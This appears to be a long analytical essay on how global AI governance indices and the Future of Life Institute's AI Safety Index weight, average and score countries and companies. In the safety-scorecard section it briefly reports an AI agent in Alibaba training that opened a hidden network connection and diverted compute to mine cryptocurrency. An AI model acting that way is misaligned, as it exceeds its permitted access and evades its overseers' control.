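The study reconstructed ILIA's structure and re-sorted its sub-indicators along five axes of inclusion to see which of these the index emphasised, measured weakly or left out. It then proposed new sub-indicators. The sorting involves judgement about content, and another researcher might classify some items differently. The study also does not establish that any country's rank would change. But it gives reason to doubt that producing an index in the region removes the bias, since researchers there also depend on data that governments and companies already collect. New indicators on community control of data will have the same limitation unless somebody pays for fieldwork.

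### When openness costs points

Publishing information usually raises a country's score, but publishing evidence of government abuse of AI can lower it. GIRAI's team reduces the scores of 35 countries by 4% to 10% for documented misuse. The list includes Canada, Portugal and Uruguay but not Turkmenistan, one of the most closed countries in the world.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an open country and a closed country each misuse AI in four of GIRAI's categories. Journalists have an 80% chance of uncovering the misuse in any one category in the open country, and a 20% chance in the closed one. About 82% of the time, the open country will have three or four categories on record and lose 9% or 10% of its score. The closed country will just as often have none or one on record and lose at most 4%.

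Adams and colleagues acknowledge that "detection bias" may count against transparent countries. They reply that their cases come from such varied countries that the data can evidently be collected. Their list does include Belarus, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia, which shows that researchers can find some abuses in closed countries, but not that they find the same share as in transparent ones.

Adams and colleagues hold up the Netherlands' register of government algorithms and its Open Government Act as models of disclosure, yet the country is also among the 35 with documented misuse. Disclosure of government algorithms is one of three policy topics in one of five dimensions, so it can add at most 4 points to a country's score (0.6 × 1/3 × 1/5 × 100). For a country with 70 points before the penalty, one documented case lowers the score by 2.8 points and four lower it by 7. Secrecy is still not the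 better strategy overall, because GIRAI also rewards access to public information and strong civil society, and its ten highest-ranked countries are all democracies. But the penalty is a poor guide to which governments misuse AI most.

Correcting the bias would be difficult. The team could increase the penalty where the press is less free, but it would then be penalizing governments for abuses nobody had found. Adams and colleagues suggest using the data to study how the documentation of misuse relates to democratic freedoms, which would at least give some idea of how large the bias is.

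### Secrecy and China's score

Oxford Insights has similar difficulty judging capability. Iida and colleagues write that China's position "likely understates its true capabilities" because the Chinese government reveals little about its initiatives, outsiders have limited access to deployment data, and China's technology sector runs largely apart from Western platforms and standards. They think the gap with the United States is almost certainly narrower than the ranking suggests.

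Most of their evidence concerns research, models and chips. They note, for example, that China's output of AI research in 2024 matched that of the United States, Britain and the EU combined. But China already scores well in those areas, and missing information could matter most for its weak point, public sector adoption. If Oxford Insights replaced China's 49.02 on that pillar with an estimate of 80, about South Korea's level, China's total would rise from 76.3 to 80.9, moving it from 8th to 2nd.

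Whether such a correction would reward secrecy depends on what the index is meant to measure. If it measures what a state can do, its makers should use their best estimate, just as a military analyst would not assume that a state has only the missiles it discloses, and a low score for secrecy would be wrong. If it measures whether AI benefits the public, the missing information is part of the result, because citizens cannot appeal against a system they do not know about, and the hidden projects may include failures and abuses as well as successes. Oxford's question, how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", mixes capability with public benefit.

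Iida and colleagues cautiously left China's score unchanged and added a comment suggesting that the country is probably stronger than its data show. In the 2022 edition, African countries with no open data figure simply received a zero. The difference in treatment has some basis, since an analyst has more reason to suspect hidden strength in China than in a small poor country. But a rule that adjusts only for suspected strength would favour states that are already strong. Publishing a low and a high estimate for every country with large gaps in its data would treat them alike and show readers how much the scores depend on guesses about missing data.

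### The case for scoring documents

The main advantage of documents as evidence is that other people can check them. Diallo and colleagues could show that Stanford's list was wrong because whether Mauritius had a strategy was a matter of fact. If a panel had given Mauritius six out of ten for AI governance, nobody could have disproved the score in the same way.

Prabhakar and colleagues take this idea furthest. For seven countries and the EU, they propose scoring all official texts on AI instead of just the best-known law. They tie each score to the provision that supports it, and record how they searched, what evidence was missing and when they stopped. They record legal force separately, because a detailed recommendation and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct but create different obligations. Computing power and economic size earn no points. GIRAI's team similarly archives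 its sources and records each correction.

The alternative to scoring documents is often to ask experts how well a government behaves in practice. Their impressions also contain political assumptions. An expert rating AI governance in Switzerland may think of the country's reputation for good administration, and one rating Benin may know little about it. The choice of experts matters too, because human rights lawyers would notice different things from industrial planners. Expert ratings are harder to dispute than document scores, because a reader has to find another expert instead of opening the document.

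This is a strong reason to trust a document score as a measure of documents, but no reason to treat it as a measure of practice. Prabhakar and colleagues accept this limit and say they evaluate what a set of policies provides on paper. Oxford's "policy capacity" is open to objection because the name implies more than what is on paper.

Researchers can also check some kinds of practice, though this takes more work. About two dozen countries in GIRAI require public disclosure of government algorithms. Researchers could send officials in each country the same disclosure request, in the local language, and record how many replied and whether the answers were useful. The result would be as easy to verify as a law. Governments might learn to answer researchers more promptly than everyone else, so the requests would have to come from ordinary citizens.

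## How weights and averages decide the order

Even if researchers could check practice as reliably as they check documents, they would still have to combine their findings into one number, and the rule they use can decide who comes first. Weights set how much of one good thing makes up for the loss of another. GIRAI gives government policy a weight of 0.6 and civil society a weight of 0.1, so a country that loses one point on policy needs six more on civil society to recover its score. Someone who thinks six is too many has a political disagreement with the GIRAI team, even if they accept all the data.

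### Two invented countries

Suppose country A has published many AI rules but has few independent groups to monitor them. Country B has fewer rules but an active civil society and better courts.

| | Government policy | Civil society | Background conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 85 | 20 | 50 |
| Country B | 60 | 80 | 70 |

With GIRAI's weights, A comes first:

A: 0.6 × 85 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 51 + 2 + 15 = 68

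B: 0.6 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 36 + 8 + 21 = 65

A's 25-point lead on policy is worth 15 points of the final score. B's lead on civil society is 60 points but is worth only 6, and its 20-point lead on background conditions is worth another 6. With equal weights, B wins easily:

A: (85 + 20 + 50) / 3 = 51.7

B: (60 + 80 + 70) / 3 = 70

A small change to GIRAI's weights would reverse the order. If the other two pillars keep their ratio of one to three, A leads only when policy has more than about 54.5% of the total weight, so cutting policy's share from 60% to 54% would put B ahead.

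Both calculations use the ordinary weighted average, or arithmetic mean, which allows full compensation between pillars. The geometric mean multiplies the pillar scores instead of adding them, after raising each to the power of its weight. With GIRAI's weights, this puts B ahead:

A: 85^0.6 × 20^0.1 × 50^0.3 = 14.376 × 1.349 × 3.234 = 62.7

B: 60^0.6 × 80^0.1 × 70^0.3 = 11.665 × 1.550 × 3.577 = 64.7

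The geometric mean penalises imbalance because it depends on the proportional change in each score. Ten more points on civil society would raise A's score by 50%, from 20 to 30, but B's by only 12.5%, from 80 to 90. Either gain would add one point to the arithmetic mean, but A's would add about 2.6 points to the geometric mean and B's about 0.8. A country therefore gains most by improving where it scores lowest, and a zero on any pillar makes the whole score zero.

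The exchange rate between policy and civil society also stops being fixed. A point of policy is now worth about 1.4 points of civil society for A, which scores high on policy and low on civil society, but 8 points for B. The geometric mean therefore has its own political assumption, that balance is good in itself. Someone who thinks a society can reasonably rely mostly on its government, or mostly on its citizens, has no reason to accept the penalty for imbalance.

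### Measuring how much the choices matter

Since nobody can prove one set of weights correct, statisticians test how much the ranking depends on them. The standard method comes from a 2005 article in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* by Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola, who tried it on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index. Uncertainty analysis recalculates the index under many combinations of the reasonable choices its builders could have made and records the range of results. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which step in building the index causes most of the spread.

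The two invented countries are enough to show how it works. There are two choices, each with two options, so there are four possible results:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 | A 68.0, B 65.0 | A 62.7, B 64.7 |
| Equal weights | A 51.7, B 70.0 | A 44.0, B 69.5 |

B wins three times out of four. To find out which choice matters more, take the gap between the countries in each cell and calculate:

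share due to a choice = variance of the average gap under each of its options / variance of all the gaps

Changing the weights accounts for about 93% of the variation in the gap, and changing the type of mean for about 7%. For a reader who disputes the order of these two countries, it is therefore more useful to argue about the weights. These percentages could differ for other countries, since they depend on the countries' scores as well as on the method.

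### GIRAI's 47 rankings

GIRAI's auditors took the same approach, using a tool adapted from one by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They produced 42 rankings by combining seven ways of putting the data on a common scale, three sets of weights (GIRAI's own, equal, and random within a set range) and two types of mean.

Another five use only the order of countries, not the size of the gaps between them. Two are Borda counts, which give the best of the 135 countries on each indicator 134 points, the next 133, and so on down to zero. A third, the Copeland rule, compares countries in pairs and gives each country the weights of the pillars on which it leads. Country A would beat country B by 0.6 to 0.4, and the margin would be the same if A's lead on policy were one point instead of 25.

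Adeleke and colleagues report that ranks at the top and bottom of GIRAI hardly moved when the scoring method changed. Changing the scaling method made little difference as long as the auditors used the arithmetic mean. Equal weights mattered more, because they raise civil society from a tenth of the score to a third. The Copeland method and the geometric mean changed the ranks most, and the geometric mean had its largest effect when combined with equal weights.

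The auditors had already adjusted the geometric mean so that a zero on one pillar would not make a country's total zero. They added 50 to every pillar score before multiplying and subtracted 50 at the end. The same adjustment would give country A 65.5 and country B 64.8, which puts A ahead again. A precaution against zeros can therefore decide the winner, and replacing 50 with another number could also change it.

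The published table gives each country a rank interval:

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26 to 49 |
| Qatar | 52 | 50 to 66 |
| Saudi Arabia | 67 | 67 to 81 |
| Ethiopia | 73 | 69 to 91 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| Mexico | 81 | 63 to 85 |

China has the widest interval of all 135 countries. The American and Chinese intervals don't overlap, so the United States' lead over China is fairly safe within this set of methods. China and South Africa are 35 places apart in the ranking, but their intervals overlap between 48th and 72nd. The overlap alone doesn't prove that any single method puts South Africa ahead, because the ends of the two intervals may come from different methods.

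China, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Ethiopia have published ranks at or near the best end of their intervals, while South Africa, Ukraine and Mexico are near the worst end of theirs. This is probably because most of the alternative weights count government policy less, which lowers countries that depend on their policy scores. For example, Ethiopia scores slightly higher than South Africa under GIRAI's weights, but equal weights would give Ethiopia 23.8 points and South Africa 39.1. One exception is the Netherlands, which has strong courts and an active civil society but is also at the best end of its interval (5th, with a range of 5th to 13th).

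Ethiopia would still lead South Africa, 24.0 to 21.1, under a geometric mean of their published pillar scores with GIRAI's weights. South Africa's scores are also unbalanced, and its weak pillar is policy, which carries the most weight. The geometric mean therefore does not generally favor countries with strong civil society. It helped country B because B had no weak pillar.

### The methods left out of the intervals

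Each country's interval is based on 13 results, which are its ranks in the 15 rankings that use a linear scale and the arithmetic mean, minus the best and the worst. The intervals exclude all 21 rankings that use a geometric mean and all five that use only the order of countries. This choice leaves out the methods that moved ranks most, which makes the ranking look steadier than it did in the full exercise.

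Adeleke and colleagues explain that rankings built directly from the order of countries on each indicator mostly ignore GIRAI's pillars and weights, so they no longer test GIRAI itself. This is a good reason to leave those rankings out. The team also points out that the data contain many zeros, because AI governance is a young field and many governments have done nothing yet on some topics. A geometric mean penalizes those zeros heavily. Some of the zeros may only mean that researchers found no public record, which strengthens the team's case.

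Their other reason, that the smaller set is easier to interpret and consistent with the index's adopted method, is weaker. Readers consult an interval to learn how much the adopted method matters, and they cannot learn that from methods chosen because they resemble it. The team also defends the arithmetic mean as "vital for contextualizing early-stage development". In effect, a country should get credit for what it has done even if it has done nothing in other areas. That is a reasonable view of how to treat latecomers, but also a political one, because it lets a country with many rules and hardly any civil society rank well.

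In the annex, the team openly describes the excluded methods, lists them by how much they moved the ranks and acknowledges that the ranking is sensitive to weights. But it understates the effect on intervals by calling it important for "a few countries". By its own count, 65.2% of countries move ten places or fewer in the linear set, and the remaining third, 47 countries, move more. A second column with intervals from all 47 rankings would let readers judge the exclusions for themselves.

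### Stanford's sliders

Readers can do some of the recalculation themselves with the *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, whose web page invites users to adjust the weights "to reflect their own perspectives". Each pillar and indicator has a slider from 0 to 10, and the score is the weighted average. Only the ratios between the sliders matter, so setting all of them to 10 gives the same ranking as setting all of them to 5.

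Users can move the sliders to see which results are fragile. China published the most AI journal papers in 2023, so a user who set every other weight to zero would put China first. But with the default weights, the United States scored 70.06 on that year's data and China 40.17. Fattorini and colleagues also found the United States ahead on most pillars, so only a user with an unusual view of what matters would reverse the order.

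Sliders also let other researchers choose which parts of the index to count. Schwab and colleagues, who score middle powers in AI, used the Stanford rank as part of their measure of technology, but gave weight only to research and development, talent and infrastructure. They left out the economy, responsible AI, policy and public opinion. That suits a measure of technical capacity, but it means a country's "Stanford rank" in another index may not be the rank that Stanford published.

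Users cannot add an indicator, change how the tool fills in missing figures (it uses the median of all countries), or switch to a geometric mean. Someone who thinks that no amount of investment should make up for a total neglect of responsible AI can raise the weight on responsible AI, but this only increases the lead in investment a country needs to offset that neglect.

The tool also has a switch between national totals and figures per head of population, which can matter more than the weights. The newest results found here come from the 2025 edition, which Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, extended to cover data through 2024. The scores per person come from Ullah, in *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*, and NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* has the same totals for the top three:

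| Place | By national totals | By figures per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, 78.60 | Luxembourg, 46.84 |
| 2 | China, 36.95 | Singapore, 43.72 |
| 3 | India, 21.59 | United States, 27.29 |

China and India both drop out of the top three when the tool divides by population, and Singapore rises from 6th to 2nd. But per-person figures can change sharply for very small countries. Luxembourg has about 680,000 people, so one newly funded company there adds as much per person as roughly 500 would in the United States.

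The United States leads the totals by more than 40 points, so changing the weights will seldom move it from first place. Only 1.7 points separate South Korea in 4th place (17.24) from Canada in 10th (15.56), with the United Kingdom, Singapore, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and Japan in between. A user could reorder these seven countries by moving the weight sliders slightly.

For 2025, Stanford's team also cut the indicators used for scoring from 42 to 23 and merged education, diversity and workforce measures into one talent pillar, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. The article says that India climbed from 7th to 3rd and attributes this to both its growing strength and a framework that suits it. But Stanford HAI's own announcement of the 2024 edition, *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*, put India 4th. Perhaps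 the team recalculated the earlier year with the new indicators. If so, the change of method alone lowered India's older rank from 4th to 7th, which accounts for three of the four places it reportedly gained. Stanford HAI plans to update the tool again by the end of 2026, according to its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### Equal weights

Publishers often defend equal weights as neutral. If nobody can show that one pillar matters more than another, equal weights are simple to explain and hard to manipulate. They may also make little difference to the ranking. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) scores countries on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could have feelings. Its two heaviest categories each count for 20%. Switching to six equal weights of 16.7% produced an order whose rank correlation with the original was 0.995, where 1 means an identical order, and moved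 only one jurisdiction to a different tier.

But that was a small change, because the original weights were nearly equal. Giving 30% each to two other categories and 10% to each of the rest moved ten jurisdictions to a different tier, although the rank correlation was still 0.957. The United Kingdom and the European Union stayed on top and Russia and Turkey at the bottom throughout.

A high rank correlation can also hide a large change for one country. If one country in a list of 135 fell 30 places and the 30 below it each moved up one, the correlation would be

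1 − 6 × (30² + 30 × 1²) / (135 × (135² − 1)) = 0.998

The correlation between two rankings can be close to 1 even when one country has fallen sharply, so a test of weights should report intervals for individual countries as well as the correlation.

The deeper problem with equal weights is deciding what to make equal. In the Fudan index, where the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance weights four dimensions equally, the United States leads China by 6.1 points, and without inclusiveness the lead would be 13. If the team had instead split inclusiveness into two dimensions, say access and aid, and both halves had averaged the same as the whole, equal weights on five dimensions would have given

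United States: (4 × 77.5 + 60.4) / 5 = 74.1

China: (4 × 71.4 + 75.1) / 5 = 72.1

and a lead of about 2. All three versions have equal weights. The team made its political choice when it drew up the list of dimensions, and the Center itself describes making inclusiveness and sustainability top-level dimensions as its original contribution.

In GIRAI, as in the 2024 Oxford index, equal weights at one level produce unequal weights at another. The five dimensions count equally, and so do the indicators within each part of a dimension, but some dimensions have three policy indicators and others have four. Support for reskilling workers therefore makes up 4% of a country's score (0.6 × 1/5 × 1/3), while access to redress for people harmed by AI makes up 3% (0.6 × 1/5 × 1/4). This difference could arise without anyone on the team deciding that reskilling matters a third more than redress.

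### Weights from the data

A builder can instead let the data set the weights. The best-known technique is principal component analysis, which looks for the combination

score = a₁ × indicator₁ + a₂ × indicator₂ + …

that makes countries' scores vary as much as possible, with the squares of the a's adding up to 1. No official or expert has to say what matters, and two analysts with the same data and settings will get the same weights.

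The technique finds the pattern that best separates countries, which need not be the most important thing about them. If every country guaranteed a right to appeal against automated decisions, that indicator would not vary and would get no weight, however much the right mattered. An indicator that varies independently of the others also tends to get little weight. In GIRAI, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources has a correlation of only 0.14 with the rule of law, the other background condition in its dimension. A statistical method would probably shrink the weight on clean energy, but we can't use correlations to decide whether a responsible country should run its data centres on coal.

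Statistical goals can also conflict. GIRAI's auditors found that the indicator for fairness and non-discrimination had a correlation of 0.93 with the score for its dimension, compared with 0.70 for environmental impact. They concluded that fairness was partly redundant, so the team could have reduced its weight and raised the weight on environmental impact. Principal component analysis would tend to do the opposite, because it gives more weight to indicators that correlate with the rest. The analyst has to decide whether correlated indicators are important or double-counted. Adeleke and colleagues kept the weights equal for simplicity and ease of communication.

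The *2025 Southeast Asia Eleven Nations Influence Index Report* (2025), which ranks countries on general influence rather than AI, uses weights calculated by an algorithm. When its researchers raised or lowered one indicator's weight at a time by 20%, Indonesia, Singapore and Malaysia stayed in the top three. When they resampled the data 10,000 times, Indonesia always came first and Singapore came second or third, while Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines varied more in rank.

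These tests can show whether noise in the data would change the order. They reveal little about whether the weights were right, because every test stays close to the algorithm's weights. A 20% increase would raise GIRAI's civil society weight from 0.1 to 0.12, but the people who object to that weight want something like 0.3. A ranking can easily pass a robustness test that includes only small changes.

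### Weights from experts

Using an expert panel at least makes it clear that setting weights requires judgment. Stanford's default weights come from four senior members of the team that makes the tool. Each separately weighted the pillars and indicators, and Fattorini and colleagues took the median. GIRAI's core team set its first weights in much the same way. Both panels consisted of insiders who had helped decide what the index should measure, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would agree.

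Both teams also let data quality affect the weights. The Stanford panel thought education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because the data covered too few countries well. GIRAI's team gave a similar reason for the low weight on civil society. Relying less on bad data is sensible, but readers then can't tell whether a low weight means the experts thought the subject unimportant or the figures unreliable. Publishing separate numbers for importance and confidence in the data would make this clear. Indices weighted this way will also tend to favour things that governments and companies already count.

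Experts may be able to answer some questions about weights, such as whether binding rules prevent more harm than training programmes do, or whether a patent count is a good sign of innovation. They have no special authority on how much economic growth would justify a loss of privacy, so the answer to that sort of question depends largely on who sits on the panel.

Taking the median hides disagreement that readers need to see. Suppose four panellists rate the importance of civil society at 1, 2, 8 and 9 out of 10. The median is 5, which looks like a moderate consensus even though no panellist gave a middling rating. It would be better to adapt the approach of Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola by calculating a separate ranking from each panellist's weights and publishing the range of positions each country takes. Countries that rank high under all four sets of weights would have a strong claim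 to their place, and readers could see which panellist's priorities had put the others where they are.

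## What company safety scorecards reward

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The Future of Life Institute therefore makes its value choices when it selects the evidence, groups it, and chooses the reviewers.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are American or American-owned, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and Mistral, which is French. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, research papers and news reports. They also sent out a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. They sorted everything under 37 indicators in six domains:

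| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, major incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How well a company's published plan identifies and limits severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that outperforms people |
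| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary agreements, positions on legislation |

Seven reviewers graded the companies, each on the domains closest to their expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so existential safety, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten. If reviewers weighted all indicators in a domain equally, each existential safety indicator would account for 4.2% of the total and each information sharing indicator for 1.7%. The reviewers' actual weights are not public, so these shares are rough estimates.

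An advantage of judgement over a formula, such as GIRAI's fixed penalty for documented misuse, is that reviewers can consider how a company handled an incident. Alibaba researchers reported that an AI agent in training had opened a hidden connection out of the company's network and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Reviewers took the incident into account but credited Alibaba with handling it properly.

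The results were:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
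| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

The last three fail overall. The letters seem to be rounded down. Mistral's five Fs and one D- would average about 0.12, but its score is 0.33, so some reviewers graded it above F. Rounding can also exaggerate changes. OpenAI fell from C+ to C overall because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 cut-off.

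The four editions since 2024 give these scores:

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
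| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 |

Most of the improvement at the top came before the end of 2025. Meta went from last of six to fourth of nine. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half within a year. The institute changed some indicators and reviewers between editions, so part of that swing may come from the grading.

### Existential safety as a domain of its own

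The institute bases a sixth of the score on whether a company has a credible plan for AI that could escape human control, mainly because losing control could not be undone. It adds that leading governance frameworks do not address the subject explicitly, and that several of the companies expect to build AI of this kind within two to five years. It is fair to ask companies that expect this for their plans.

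Someone who doubts the forecast will see the domain as a test of whether companies believe it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" that help large companies lobby for rules to shut out smaller ones. Mistral's F is partly for lacking a plan to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, which Mensch says he doesn't believe in. In its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute said companies could instead make clear that they did not intend to build such systems. Mensch's scepticism is not quite such a statement, because a company can build a dangerous system without believing it possible.

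The score gives more weight to possible catastrophes than to current harms. Risk assessment and safety frameworks also deal mostly with catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons, so about half of the score concerns disasters that have not happened. Current harms, which include lawsuits over suicides and sexualised images of children, make up a sixth. The institute concedes that this domain probably understates real harm because it relies on benchmarks.

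The letter grades allow a rough test of how much the choice matters:

| Company | All six domains | Without existential safety | Only current harms, governance and information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.23 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
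| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Dropping the existential safety domain raises every company's score but doesn't change the ranking. Including it makes the whole industry look worse, which is presumably what the institute wants readers to notice. If all three domains about catastrophe are dropped, Alibaba ties with Meta and DeepSeek passes xAI, but the top three and Mistral keep their positions.

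### Voluntary frameworks and state rules

In a safety framework, a company says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have only signed shared commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. xAI's framework earned a D, the best grade below Meta's, even though a reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

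Chinese companies are legally required to register algorithms with the government, pass security assessments before launch and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and loss of a licence. The institute gives reviewers a summary of these rules with each domain, but it says the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect the regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". It warns each of them, in identical words, that relying entirely on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety.

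This view is more reasonable than it may sound. According to the institute's own summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the severe risks covered by the risk assessment domain, such as AI that helps with weapons or replicates itself. The binding rules deal mainly with content, data and labelling, so a company that only obeys them may not have tested its models for severe risks. Companies also understand their own systems earlier and better than any ministry does.

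One objection to the standard is that it was formed in a country where companies had to regulate themselves because the state did not. The Future of Life Institute cautioned in its Summer 2025 edition that it was scoring companies on norms, such as self-governance, that are less prominent in China. Its attitude to deference has also shifted. In Winter 2025 it praised safety practices that Chinese regulation requires, and it counted Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as progress. Seven months later it criticised Z.ai for "complete passivity". The two judgements are compatible, since a company can be willing to defer to authorities in an emergency without having taken any precautions against one, but Z.ai had also told the institute that it had an unpublished strategy of its own.

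American frameworks are no longer purely voluntary either. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Anthropic's second framework, from March 2026, is a compliance document for Californian and EU law. The institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but does not say that American companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment. An even-handed panel would credit both groups for obeying the law or credit neither.

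Equal treatment would help Chinese companies only modestly. If reviewers had given Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the C- that Meta got for its framework, Z.ai would have scored about 1.05 and still come fifth, and DeepSeek would have reached about 0.75 and passed xAI. The companies' larger problem is that they publish almost nothing about tests for dangerous abilities, though Chinese law does not forbid them from doing so.

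The institute calls Mistral's last place "European dissonance", because the EU leads on AI regulation. But Mistral's rank is a weak test of European law. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The European Commission also could not fine model developers until August 2026, two months after the evidence cutoff. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies report to a regulator on the safety of their most powerful models, and reviewers would not see those reports.

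Secrecy does not explain everything, because Mistral also did badly on safety benchmarks, which outsiders run without the company's help. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral replied that the index penalises open models, whose business users choose their own safety controls. The index does include protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, which a company can hardly prevent once the model is public. But Z.ai also publishes its models, and it got a C- for current harms while Mistral got an F.

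Mistral's reply raises the larger question of whose safety practices an index should score. Stanford HAI's 2026 report on responsible AI describes uncertainty over whether the developers of AI systems or the customers who buy them should be accountable. The state could also be accountable. Airline passengers, for example, seldom read an airline's safety policy, because they rely on licensing, inspections and accident investigators.

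Suppose two companies run the same safety tests, one because an inspector insists and the other by choice. Their users are equally safe today, but the companies would differ if the inspector left or a danger arose that the rules did not cover. A scorecard meant to measure how much danger people face should therefore score a company and its regulator together, while one meant to show which company to trust with an unregulated danger should score what each company does unprompted.

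The institute scores only companies because it publishes the index to create what it calls "reputational pressure", which a company can feel only about things it can change. Oddly, though, the panel concludes that the credibility of AI safety can no longer rest on self-governance, so it is grading companies on how well they do something it thinks is inadequate. This is coherent, but it means that a good grade for a framework is not evidence that frameworks work.

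### Military contracts as a harm

The Summer 2026 edition added an indicator on military use to the current harms category. It covers how much a company supplies armed forces and what limits it sets. If reviewers weighted it equally with the other eight indicators in the category, it would make up about 1.9% of the total score.

The institute argues that failures in a commercial product cause deaths when the military uses it, and that defence contracts tempt companies to relax their policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once prohibited military uses that they now seek out. Google and Anthropic argue that democracies need the best AI to defend themselves. Mensch of Mistral says that a defence ministry has more legitimacy than a supplier to decide how weapons are used. Whether arming a democratic state is a harm is a political question that a Ukrainian and a pacifist would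 answer differently.

The indicator also combines the amount of military work with the quality of the limits on it, and the two can conflict. Anthropic, for example, was early to sell to American intelligence and defence agencies. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use of its models, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared it a supply-chain risk. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic's model Claude may have played a part in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where at least 175 people died. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this by the evidence cutoff.

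Reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements". xAI sells to the Pentagon and emphasises what its products offer soldiers rather than limits on their use, and Mensch has signalled that small Mistral models could go into autonomous weapons. Neither company drew a similar comment, although both failed the domain. Anthropic has the most explicit limits, and reviewers may have criticised it most explicitly because they expected more of it.

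The criticism did Anthropic little visible harm. Its grade for current harms rose from C+ to B- in the edition that introduced the indicator, and remains the best of the nine. The institute's summary also contains a careless error. It attributes to xAI a commitment to military AI "without ideological constraints", but the institute's own evidence sheet attributes those words to the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

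### Pauses and lobbying

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it weakened this to a promise to delay as needed only while it believed it had a significant lead. Google DeepMind first said in its framework that it would put work on hold, then that it might, and has made no such commitment since version 3. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system without comparable safeguards. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest risk level with one to develop with mitigations.

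Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, so a company that pauses alone may do no good and could do harm by leaving the lead to less careful developers. The panel answers that if every company waits for the others, none will ever pause. Both are right about the incentives. If each company will pause only when the others do, then everyone pausing and everyone continuing are both stable outcomes. Moving from the second to the first takes either a company willing to go first or an agreement that outsiders can verify. Whether a company should be marked down for not going first depends on whether one thinks others would follow.

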